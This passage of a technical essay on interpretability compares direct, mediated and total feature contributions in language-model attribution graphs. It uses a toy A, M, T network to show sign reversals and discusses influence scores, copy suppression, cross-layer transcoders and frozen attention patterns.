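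There are too many paths to test each one, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path has at most the effect of its final segment. This can fail when a node receives large inputs of opposite signs, because its output may then be small even though one of its inputs matters a lot.

On GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for sentences like the one about Mary and John, but only 47.6% of the links. On a public benchmark, the version that replaces a path's effect with its effect on another prompt found a circuit whose performance was 0.02 from the model's, which tied for the smallest distance. For the larger model Qwen-2.5, the distance on the same task was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of a random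 circuit, while one gradient method reached 0.01. The researchers suspect that the search found too few links. A lower threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially.

The components in this study were attention heads and MLPs. A feature-level graph has far more nodes, so this kind of search seems practical only between a few features a researcher has already chosen.

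### Adding up all paths

The influence score, with which Ameisen and colleagues prune their attribution graphs, gives up on separate paths and adds them all together. It works with shares: the size of an edge, without its sign, divided by the total size of the edges into the same node. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the formula for summing paths gives

$$P+P^2+P^3+\dots=(I-P)^{-1}-I.$$

Suppose N is absent and T receives 1.0 from A, 0.8 from M and 0.5 from its other input. All other inputs count as nodes.

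| Edge | Contribution | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| A to M | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Other input to M | −1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| A to T | 1.0 | 1.0/2.3 ≈ 0.43 |
| M to T | 0.8 | 0.8/2.3 ≈ 0.35 |
| Other input to T | 0.5 | 0.5/2.3 ≈ 0.22 |

A's direct share is 0.43, and its share through M is 0.75 × 0.35, or 0.26. Its influence score on T is therefore about 0.70.

A's score is the probability that a random walk backward from T passes through A. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, with larger shares more likely. It ends at a node with no inputs, which in an attribution graph is a token or an error node. The scores of these end nodes add up to 1, so the total score of the error nodes is the fraction of the graph's influence that starts in errors.

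The score is convenient for pruning because it always lies between 0 and 1 and one matrix calculation covers every path. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose only 20% of the behavior explained.

Removing A lowers T from 2.3 to 0.5, a drop of 78%, but A's influence score is only 0.70. The score is lower because it gives a quarter of the credit for M to an input that reduces M. If M inhibited T with a weight of −0.4, A's score would still be 0.70, although removing A would lower T by only 0.2. The score also depends on which inputs count as nodes, and without the two other inputs it would be 1. It measures how much of the connection strength into T passes through A, which is a reasonable basis for deciding what to look at, but it has neither the sign nor the units of an effect.

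In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) define a different score with a similar name, the "direct influence" of one node on a later one. On a corrupted prompt, they measure how much the output recovers when they restore both nodes to their normal values, then subtract the recovery from restoring only the earlier node. They interpret a large positive difference as a sign that the later node mediates part of the earlier node's effect.

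In simple cases the difference is nearly the opposite of A's direct influence on M. Suppose A is off on the corrupted prompt and T is the output. Restoring A also brings M back to 2, so restoring M as well changes nothing. The "direct influence" of A on M is then 0, although M depends on A and passes on 0.8 of its effect. If M were off for reasons unrelated to A, restoring it would add its whole effect on T, and the link from A to M would get a high score even though A doesn't affect M. The difference measures what the later node adds once the earlier one is restored, so it can't stand in for a direct contribution.

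## When direct and mediated contributions have opposite signs

In the A, M, T network, A has so far raised T both directly and through M. Suppose instead that M inhibits T through a negative weight, and everything else stays the same. A has an activation of 2 and contributes 1.0 to T directly. M also has an activation of 2, which falls to 0 without A, and T receives 0.5 from elsewhere.

With a weight of −0.9, M subtracts 1.8 from T's pre-activation, which is then 1.0 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. If we remove A, M also switches off and T's pre-activation rises to 0.5. A's total contribution is therefore −0.8, although its direct contribution is +1.0. Reading the direct connection and ablating A thus lead to opposite conclusions about whether A excites or inhibits T.

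| M's weight to T | Direct | Mediated (ablation) | Total (ablation) | Total (gradient) | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| −0.9 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.71 |

At −0.5, the two routes cancel, so removing A has no effect on T, much as the boulder in Mueller's example has no effect on the hiker's survival. At −0.4, the two ways of measuring the total give opposite signs, +0.2 for ablation and −0.2 for gradient times activation.

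Both totals are correct. If A weakens slightly, M weakens with it, and T gains more from the reduced inhibition than it loses in direct input. Once A falls below 2/3, M is off, and any further reduction only takes away direct input. T returns to its normal value when A reaches 0.4 and is 0.2 below normal when A is gone. Cutting A by less than 80% therefore raises T, while removing it completely lowers T. The two totals have opposite signs for any weight from M to T between −1/2 and −1/3.

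Multiplying A by −1, as Ameisen and colleagues usually do in their experiments, can reverse the sign again. Suppose the weight from M to T is −0.9. Changing A from 2 to −2 lowers T's direct input by 2.0. M can't fall below 0, so the drop in M raises T by only 1.8, and T ends up 0.2 lower. This experiment would seem to confirm the direct arrow, even though removing A raises T by 0.8.

The result also depends on which layers can respond. Ameisen and colleagues' "constrained patching" fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers and lets only later layers respond. If the range extends to T's layer, M can't pass on A's effect, and removing A lowers T by 1.0. If the range ends before M's layer, removing A raises T by 0.8 (assuming that A writes only at its own layer). They point out that the first setup must agree with the direct arrow when attention patterns are fixed. In their acronym experiments,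 they chose the range for each group of features that suppressed the model's answer most. This is a reasonable way to find where a group acts, but it could hide sign reversals, because the suppression is weaker when an opposing route can respond.

### Influence without signs

The influence score ignores signs, so it barely changes in the table. It is 0.70 even at −0.5, where removing A has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues' check of influence between features also used the absolute sizes of ablation effects, so it couldn't reveal a wrong sign.

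Ignoring the signs helps with pruning. A method that pruned by signed totals would discard A, whose total is −0.5, although A accounts for most of the input to M and much of the input to T. *SCAN* (2026), a method for updating a language model's knowledge, prunes by a total attribution that sums the products of direct attributions along paths of every length. If such a sum keeps the signs, two strong but opposing paths from a source can cancel, making the source look irrelevant.

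Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. M then has no influence on T, and A's score is 0.67 whether M's weight is −0.4 or −0.9. This seems worse because, if M affects nothing else in the graph, pruning will remove it and leave an excitatory arrow from A to T without showing the inhibition. Their published pseudocode uses absolute values.

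### Where opposing paths come from

Statisticians call direct and mediated effects with opposite signs inconsistent mediation, or suppression. In a textbook example, more intelligent assembly-line workers make fewer mistakes, but they also get bored more easily, and boredom causes mistakes. These two effects can cancel, leaving intelligence with no overall effect on mistakes. A researcher who looks for mediation only after finding a total effect would then miss both effects.

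*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) uses the term "feedforward motif" for two paths between the same pair of nodes. The motif is coherent if the paths have the same sign and incoherent if they don't. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its links. In a feature graph, if all the paths from A to T have the same sign, the direct and mediated contributions can't oppose each other, provided that attention patterns are fixed and each feature's activation never falls when its input rises. ReLUs and JumpReLUs meet the second condition. A Top-k rule doesn't, because a rise in one feature can push another out of the top k. With hundreds of features between a source and a target, though, some paths will almost always have opposite signs, and the signs alone don't determine whether the positive or negative contributions are larger.

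The simplest cause of opposite signs is an intermediate feature that inhibits the target. Ameisen and colleagues found inhibiting features on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features for saying a sport raise the scores of "football" and other sports, while features for basketball lower the score of "football". But these opposing inputs come mainly from different words. The path through the "say a sport" features starts at "plays" and "sport", and the path through the basketball features starts at the name. A sign reversal would require a single source to feed both paths.

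Inhibition is also easy to miss in attribution graphs, because by default they include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things switch off "can't answer" features, which then don't appear in the graph. T would also be missing at a weight of −0.9, because its pre-activation would be −0.3, but removing A would turn it on. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known name with prompts about an unknown one. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. For Top-k SAEs, Li's method serves the same purpose by reapplying the selection rule after a predicted change.

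Kendiukhov's ablations of Geneformer show that negative total contributions between learned features are common, at least by the study's thresholds. In about a fifth of the arrows from the 120 selected sources to their targets, removing the source strengthened the target. But the study didn't measure direct contributions, so it can't show how many of these sources also excite their targets directly.

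### Layers that undo the previous layer

Opposition also appears between whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text and computed the cosine similarity between different layers' additions. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In five of the seven model families, the average similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

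This opposition between adjacent layers happens on nearly all tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layers in about 12 of the 31 adjacent pairs opposed each other on a typical line break, and in about 8 on the word "sustainability", counting only similarities below −0.1. Models seem to learn this during training, since OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training but it had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have it, so not every transformer needs it.

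If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length with an average similarity of −0.2, the later one removes, on average, a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. This would make a source's total contribution smaller than its direct contribution without reversing its sign. But Patrawala and colleagues found some directions in which the next layer removes all of the earlier layer's addition, and a smaller set in which it adds more. A feature that writes in the first set of directions could have a large direct contribution to a target several layers later and almost no total contribution.

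Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer and found that the next layer adjusts its correction to the strength of what it receives. This shows that one layer responds to the other, which similarity alone does not. Attention and MLPs each produce part of the correction. In a feature graph, only the MLPs' part passes through intermediate features and counts as mediated. With attention patterns fixed, the attention heads' part belongs to the direct contribution, so the edge already includes some of the opposition.

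### Copy suppression and self-repair

The most detailed evidence of opposing paths concerns attention heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one head near the end of GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct "war" more likely.

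Among the 5% of cases in which the head had the largest effect, 80% of those sampled were of this kind. The researchers then removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression, keeping only the part of its output that lowers the score of the word it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, which is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function on ordinary text. Earlier studies of such heads had covered only narrow tasks.

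A component that copies "love" therefore raises the word's score directly and lowers it through this head. The direct and mediated effects have opposite signs, though the target is an output score rather than a feature. The mediated effect works by changing where the head attends, so an attribution graph would miss it, because the graph holds attention patterns fixed. The graph would show a negative contribution from the earlier "love" through this head, but not that the copying component caused it.

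Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. McDougall and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. They removed all three and measured the change in each later head's support for the right name over the wrong one. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because with the name movers gone they had less to suppress. Other heads, called backups, had no large negative effect in the normal run but began to support the right name after the ablation.

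A negative mediated contribution is not enough to show that an inhibiting path was active in the normal run, because suppressors and backups can give the same numbers. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's score directly, but removing the head lowers the score by only 2. A suppressor may normally subtract 1 and stop when the head is removed, or a backup may normally be off and add 1 when the head is removed. The mediated contribution is −1 in both cases, but only the suppressor lowers the score in the normal run. A gradient can help tell them apart, because it is zero through a backup that is well below its threshold.

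### How cancellation hides important components

Near-cancellation also makes gradient estimates unreliable. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and a mediated effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the mediated effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. Kramár and colleagues identify this as one of the two main ways gradient estimates miss components that matter. In the A, M, T network, this error occurs at a weight of −1/3, where the gradient total is 0 but removing A lowers T by 0.33.

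GradDrop addresses cancellation between direct and mediated effects by computing the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking the paths through that layer's output. This is equivalent to holding the output at its normal value. If the blocked layer carries the mediated effect, that effect can no longer cancel the direct one. The method then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates and multiplies by $L/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers, because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0.

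For example, suppose A and M are in different layers of a three-layer network with output T, and M's weight is −1/3. Blocking A's layer gives an estimate of 0, and blocking M's layer gives 1.0. Blocking the remaining layer gives 0, because the two routes still cancel. Multiplying the average, 1/3, by the factor of 3/2 gives a score of 0.5. In a network with 36 layers, the score would be only 1/35, or about 0.03, because 35 of the 36 estimates are 0. That is less than a tenth of the true effect, but still an improvement for a method meant to decide which components to test first.

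Kramár and colleagues tried GradDrop on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and has the model name the country. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the neurons that the plain gradient had underrated most. They compared the direct and total effects of three of these neurons. For two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have another explanation, perhaps two mediated paths that cancel.

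If the direct and mediated effects add up to the total, a direct effect larger than the total means the mediated effect has the opposite sign. With a direct-to-total ratio of 5.35 and a total effect of size 1, the mediated effect has size 4.35 or 6.35. If it is 6.35, the total also has the opposite sign to the direct effect. The published ratios ignore signs, so we can't tell which is right. These two neurons are still the clearest measured examples of the problem, but they are neurons, not learned features, and the effects are on the model's loss. Kramár and colleagues also picked them out as especially bad failures on a single pair of prompts. Among all the neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

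GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. Its benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it only for single pairs of prompts. Attribution graphs also describe single prompts, so gradient-based totals for feature pairs would be vulnerable to the same cancellation. However, GradDrop takes absolute values, so it can show that A matters to T but not whether A raises or lowers T.

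### Reporting both signs

Supporters of direct contributions can argue that the total is misleading here. At a weight of −0.9, T receives +1.0 from A and −1.8 from M. An arrow of −0.8 from A to T would describe an input that T never received, and would count M's inhibition a second time. Supporters of total contributions can reply that anyone who removes A to weaken T will strengthen it instead.

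The claims that A excites T and that A inhibits T are both right. They seem to contradict each other because "excites" and "inhibits" can describe either what T receives directly from A or what happens to T when A is removed. Reporting the direct contribution (+1.0) and the mediated contribution (−1.8) separately shows both effects, and their sum gives the total contribution, −0.8.

If A acts on T through only one intermediate, M, a graph of direct contributions is enough to show the mediated effect, because a reader can see that A excites M and that M inhibits T. With hundreds of intermediates, no reader can add up the paths by eye, and pruning may have removed some of the inhibiting features. Measuring the mediated part doesn't take much compute. Subtracting A's direct edges from the results of a single ablation gives A's mediated contribution to every later feature, as long as both measurements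 use pre-activations and the same fixed attention patterns.

Contributions through different intermediates can also cancel. If one intermediate adds 3 and another subtracts 3, the mediated contribution is 0. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) proposes scoring each component of the model separately, by taking the total attribution between two features and subtracting the attribution along all paths that avoid that component. For M in the example, the score is −0.8 − 1.0 = −1.8. A path through two components counts towards both, so the component scores don't have to add up to the total. The researchers evaluated the method on ten pruned attribution graphs, which may lack some of the weaker paths.

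A report of the two contributions should also state how they were measured, because the method can change the sign of the total. At a weight of −0.4, the mediated contribution is −0.8 when measured by removing A and −1.2 when measured by the gradient. With the direct contribution of +1.0, the total is +0.2 by removal, which means A excites T, but −0.2 by the gradient, which means A inhibits T.

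## How the choice of intermediate features changes what is direct

A's contribution splits into +1.0 direct and −1.8 mediated only because M is on the list of intermediate features. A different list gives a different split for the same network.

In the version where M raises T with a weight of 0.4, A contributes 1.0 directly and 0.8 through M. Suppose that 0.7 of the direct part stays in the residual stream and an attention head carries the other 0.3. A researcher trains a dictionary on the outputs of attention heads and finds a feature, H, that captures exactly what this head passes on. H counts as an intermediate, so A's direct contribution drops to 0.7 and its mediated contribution rises to 1.1. The network hasn't changed, and removing A still lowers T by 1.8.

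For linear routes there is a simple formula. Let $w_S(A\to T)$ be the effect on T per unit of A when the features in a set $S$ stay at their normal values. Adding H to the set gives

$$w_{S\cup\{H\}}(A\to T) = w_S(A\to T) - w_S(A\to H)\,w_S(H\to T).$$

If A's weight to H is 0.3 and H's weight to T is 0.5, the path through H has a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so adding H reduces A's direct weight to T from 0.5 to 0.35. Since A's activation is 2, its direct contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.7. Adding H can also increase the direct contribution. If the head had subtracted 0.3 and the residual stream had carried 1.3, adding H would have raised the direct contribution from 1.0 to 1.3.

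The effect of leaving a node off the list of intermediate features depends on whether that node can still respond when A is removed. Suppose M, which inhibits T with a weight of −0.9, is left off. If M can still respond, its effect becomes part of A's direct contribution, which changes from +1.0 to −0.8, the same as the total. An attribution graph, however, holds the MLP outputs fixed, including whatever its features don't capture. A's direct contribution then stays at +1.0, and the graph has no path by which A inhibits T.

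### A dictionary at every layer

An SAE's features and error add up to the residual stream at the layer it describes. Holding both at their normal values at every token therefore holds the stream at its normal value, and everything later depends only on the stream. So a feature in layer 2 can't contribute directly to a feature in layer 9 if there is an SAE on the residual stream between them. This is why every arrow in the early GPT-2-small graphs spans a single layer.

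*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for transformers that classify images. These models divide an image into hundreds of patches, which they treat as tokens, so a graph of the attention between them would be enormous. The paper averages each feature over all patches and links only features in adjacent layers.

The resulting circuits were tested on 1,500 images by removing a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how far its features in all later layers fell. The average fall was 54.5% in a standard vision transformer, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. The links thus do better than chance at finding features that depend on each other, but the baseline is high. The test also doesn't show whether the layers in between transformed a signal or just left it in the stream. A signal that stays in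 the stream unchanged for seven layers appears in the graph as a chain of seven links.

### Merging features across layers

Cross-layer transcoders shorten such chains. Suppose that with per-layer transcoders, a feature in layer 1 contributes 1 to a target directly and 2 through a near-copy of itself that it activates in layer 2. A cross-layer feature can write the outputs of both features itself, and its direct contribution is then 3.

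Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". Weighted by influence, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph included a path of length seven entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1.

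One reason to treat such a chain as one feature is that seven "Copenhagen" features may be one piece of information that the model keeps amplifying. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so older information becomes fainter unless later layers write it again.

Merging the seven copies into one feature makes a graph easier to read. It also lets the researcher keep tracing a path back where the per-layer transcoders would have missed a copy. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a different causal structure from the model. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other in later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the CLT graph is wrong about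 the mechanism.

The same problem arises when strengthening a cross-layer feature by adding its output at every layer while the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this because what the model writes in layer 2 may cause what it writes in layer 3, so adding both could count the feature's effect twice. A direct contribution between CLT features may therefore depend on several MLPs acting in sequence in the original model.

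### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is known. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is +1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

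The second layer has one neuron, $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is active only if both pairs differ. The inputs affect $i$ only through the first layer's neurons.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight first-layer features, including one for each of the four inputs with a positive answer, produced the outputs of both layers. In the CLT, the step from these features to $i$ is direct and doesn't depend on $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. Per-layer transcoders instead recovered the network's two steps.

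The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, that length grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would add $N$ separate penalties. Training therefore favors an early feature that writes the result of a later computation, if it can predict that result.

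Larger models show signs of the same bias. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next token came from the first two layers of the CLT, while with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

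The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a passage from the MIT software license. The per-layer graph has features for forms of the word "sell" and features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb-list features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a license the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, where the important features connect mainly to token features in the first two layers. That graph suggests the model has simply memorized the passage.

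The intervention is good evidence that the verb features matter, but it doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers concede that per-layer transcoders might add intermediate steps that the model doesn't take, and a reader of their work suggested that this CLT may have missed one feature. The toy network has only 16 inputs, which are easy to memorize. It proves that a CLT can replace two steps with one, but not how often this happens in a language model.

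### Paths that end in errors

An attribution graph has an error node for every layer and token, which represents the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. In the model, that part depends on earlier features, but error nodes have edges only to later nodes, so the graph omits any path through it. If the transcoders had missed M in the example with a weight of 0.4, the graph would attribute M's contribution of 0.8 to an error node. A's direct contribution would still be 1.0, but its mediated contribution would be 0, so the graph would not account for why removing A lowers T by 1.8.

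Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much errors matter. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to a graph's nodes that comes from nodes other than errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence running from the prompt's tokens to the output along paths that avoid errors altogether. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

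| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement scores may come mostly from path length. If about 80% of the influence avoids errors at each link, a path of 2.3 links keeps 0.8^2.3, or 60%, of it. With 78% per link and 3.7 links, 40% is left. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt. A CLT can therefore get a higher replacement score by merging steps, including steps that the model takes separately.

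The scores also depend on how active features are distributed across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) selects a set number of active features across layers together, rather than a fixed number in each layer. With 360 active features per token in both cases, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts.

Marks and colleagues do draw links into error nodes, which gives some idea of what the cut paths might carry. One of their circuits shows how Gemma-2 2B chooses a plural verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". At the last word, the errors in the residual stream mostly feed other errors until layer 17, where the error has a strong link to a feature for plural subjects in layer 18.

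Follow-up experiments replaced nearly all of these errors at the last word with their averages. The model's preference for the right verb fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is what remains when every node is averaged. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone didn't help, but restoring 25 features in layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring a small group of features from layers 16 to 21 recovered the preference completely. Much of the errors' effect on the verb therefore seems to pass through a few later features. But restoring a feature that already carries the answer would bring back the right verb however the model had computed it, so the experiment doesn't show what the errors represent.

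### Frozen attention

Even if the transcoders make no errors, an attribution graph's direct edges and mediated paths both omit any effect that works by changing where a head attends.

Suppose an attention head gives one earlier token a weight of 0.8. That token's content would add 5 to T at full weight, so it adds 4. The other tokens share the remaining 0.2 and contribute nothing. A feature K at that earlier token adds 2 to the token's attention score, the number from which the head computes the weight, but T doesn't take K's output as input. Without K, the weight falls to 0.35 and the token adds about 1.8 to T. K's total contribution is about 2.2 if the attention pattern can change, but zero in the attribution graph.

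Such effects can be the most important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this prompt:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The model continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier word have direct edges to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The edges are correct, but they explain only that the model copied the name, not why it attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Similarly, the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question because of information at option B, but the graph didn't show how the model had found the right option.

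### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore part of this missing explanation. A head computes its attention score from two vectors: the residual stream at the token that receives the information (the query side) and at the token that may supply it (the key side). Both vectors are sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features:

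$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{terms for constants and errors}.$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two vectors, $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, feature $i$ is on the query side, and feature $j$ is on the key side. The formula gives each feature pair's exact contribution to the score.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name seemed to combine two rules, one for attending to names in general and one for attending to names of aunts and uncles. Information from the first "Aunt" had already reached "Sally" through other heads, which matched features for first names with features for titles such as "Mr." and "Aunt".

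To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads used them to compute attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

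Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carry each edge, so they needed different nodes. An edge between transcoder features several layers apart can pass through many sequences of heads. With ten heads per layer and five layers, there are 11^5, or about 161,000, ways to pass through at most one head at each layer, not counting the choice of tokens along the way. They therefore put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head. Most contributions that were direct in the transcoder graphs are now mediated by features in the layers between. The new graphs show which heads carry each edge, but their edges are no longer linear through the MLPs.

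Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. In the example with K, it would identify the 2 points that K adds to the score, but the effect on T depends on the competing tokens. If the normal weight were 0.99, losing those 2 points would lower T by only 0.3. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores but have no automatic way to find which tokens matter. An explanation can also still stop at an error node. In the multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to options with "correct answer" features, but they could not explain much of how the model had computed those features because it was in error nodes.

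Other researchers change the attention layers to make them easier to analyze. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, explaining 90% of the attribution through attention required 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. These shorter explanations describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

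*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead replaces attention layers with sparse units that serve as nodes. In a two-layer model, these units and transcoders together gave a clear graph of how the model repeats earlier text, including the feature pairs that contribute to the attention scores. The model was too small to show more interesting behavior, but Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, now offers graphs of this kind. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does not use a replacement model. It uses a single run to find small parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a token.

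### Stating and testing the description

Supporters of direct contributions can reply that these contributions are not arbitrary just because they depend on the choice of intermediate features. In medicine, whether a drug's effect counts as direct also depends on which intermediate variables a study includes. Once a researcher has specified M and H as the intermediates, an experiment can check whether A's direct contribution is 0.7. Total contributions also depend on the dictionary, because it defines the source and the target, but they don't change with the choice of features in between.

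This is a good reply if the nodes correspond to something in the network, but it is weaker for transcoders, which replace the network's computation with their own. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a network computes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input pattern made up about 5% of the training data, a transcoder learned a feature for that exact pattern, although the network processes it like any other. The transcoder's outputs were accurate, but it computed them differently from the network.

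Olah argues that transcoders can't diverge very far, because each one has to match the network after a single step. But this constraint is weaker for CLTs, because one feature can predict the results of several steps. Olah also tried training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, which removed the memorized feature in the toy model. The results are preliminary, and Olah warns against matching these responses perfectly in real models.

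*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard than accurate outputs by requiring that changes to the replacement have the same effects as changes to the original. However, when attention patterns are frozen and the intervention reaches as far as the target's layer, the result must agree with the direct edge, so this test can't show whether the model uses an intermediate that the graph leaves out.

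A better test holds the disputed intermediate at its normal value. In the toy network with two pairs of inputs, $i$ is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are +1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1. If $b$ is then changed to +1 while $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ are held at their normal values, the real $i$ stays at 1 because it depends only on those four neurons. In the CLT's one-step circuit, the same change lowers $i$ to 0.

A researcher could apply the same approach to the license text by removing the early token features for "publish", "distribute" and "sublicense" while holding the present-tense-verb features at their normal values. If the per-layer graph is right, holding the verb features fixed should preserve much of the support for "sell" that comes from those verbs. It should make little difference if the model has only memorized the passage.

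## Which score predicts the result of an intervention

The surest way to learn what removing a feature does on a prompt is to remove it. But a prompt can have thousands of active features, and a researcher may also care about other prompts, so a score that predicts the result would help. An attribution graph provides three candidate scores: the source's activation, its direct edge to the target, and its influence score, which adds up the sizes of all the paths between the two.

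Ameisen and colleagues compared such scores with ablations in their 18-layer model. The meaning of their results depends on how they removed each feature, and removing a feature is more complicated for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) than for an SAE.

### Two ways to remove a cross-layer feature

Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, the researcher has to choose at which layers to change its output and whether to let the MLPs in between respond to the change.

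In constrained patching they may not. Ameisen and colleagues carry it out like this:

1. Run the model normally and record the output of every MLP.
2. Choose a range of layers.
3. Run the model again. At each layer in the range, ignore what the MLP would now compute. Use its recorded output instead, minus whatever the source writes at that layer.
4. After the last layer of the range, let the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

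Attention patterns keep their normal values throughout. As in the example with opposite signs, a range that reaches the target's layer gives the direct contribution. If the range ends earlier, the result also includes paths through MLPs after the range, but not those through an intermediate feature inside it.

Iterative patching lets the features inside the range respond too. After removing the source, the researcher recomputes the next layer's features from the changed residual stream, adds their new outputs to the stream, and repeats this for each layer to the end of the range. The researcher then puts the resulting stream back into the model. The measured effect is closer to a total contribution, but within the range it reflects the transcoder's response rather than the model's.

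In the earlier example, A contributes 1.0 to T directly and 0.8 through M. Suppose A writes only at layer 2, M is in layer 4 and T reads at layer 6.

| Method | Layers in the range | Fall in T |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 2 to 3 | 1.8 |
| Constrained | 2 to 5 | 1.0 |
| Iterative | 2 to 5 | 1.8 if the transcoder has a feature for M, 1.0 if it has none |

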